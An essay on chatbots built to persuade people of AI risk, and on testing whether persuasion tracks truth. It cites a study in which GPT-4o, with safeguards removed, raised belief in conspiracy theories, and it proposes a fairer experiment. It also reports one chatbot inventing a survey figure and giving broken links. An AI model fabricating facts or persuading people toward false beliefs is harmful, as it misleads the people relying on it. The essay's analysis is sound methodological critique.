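Campaigners have built chatbots to convince people that AI could kill everyone. One of them asks users for their objections and answers them. When a critic asked it about surveys of experts, it made up a figure and provided links that didn't work. Its maker replied that such mistakes were rare because most users discussed the arguments, not the surveys. The evidence that the chatbot changed minds came from users who chose to rate it, and they may have been the ones it impressed.

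Another reader asked whether someone could use the same technique to convince people that vaccines are dangerous. The maker thought the chatbot succeeded because it was right, but kept its instructions private, partly because someone might change them to make it argue for anything. The precaution was sensible, but by taking it the maker conceded much of the reader's point.

Costello and other colleagues tested this possibility in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026). They had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and the model argued either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and people rated the version that promoted the theory more highly. When the researchers told the model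 to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

Being persuaded by a chatbot is evidence for its claim only if the chatbot persuades fewer people when the claim is false. Strictly limiting it to accurate information seems to have that effect, but listeners would need a way to confirm that the limit was in place. An independent group could publish the chatbot's instructions and check a sample of its claims.

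Human persuaders should face the same test. A shared religion would help a speaker who was wrong about vaccines as much as one who was right. A frightening story about children can persuade people whether or not such cases are common. Listeners shouldn't count a sympathetic speaker or a vivid example as evidence, but that isn't a reason to avoid using them, since they may be the only way to get some people to listen.

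Studies by campaigners rarely include this test. For *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 people, including 20 friends and relatives, one of four short texts about the dangers of AI. Afterwards 79% said the text had made them more concerned, and Wilson concluded that public opinion on AI risk is easy to influence. But the study had no comparison group that read a bad argument or a text on another subject. It also asked people whether they had changed their minds instead of measuring their opinions before and after. AI Impacts did measure opinions twice, and only 20% of its participants raised their estimate of the risk. The two studies used different texts and questions, but people who have just read a warning may well say, out of politeness, that it affected them.

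A fairer experiment would recruit people who think AI catastrophe is almost impossible and people who think it is almost certain. Some would talk to a chatbot that argued the danger was real, some to one that argued against it, and some to one that only answered questions. All three chatbots would use only facts that both sides had checked. If the facts changed people's minds, those who talked to the third chatbot should end up closer together, since some would have started with estimates of the risk that were too high and others with estimates that were too low. If everyone moved towards the opinion of whoever built their chatbot, the chatbots would have persuaded them without teaching them much about AI.
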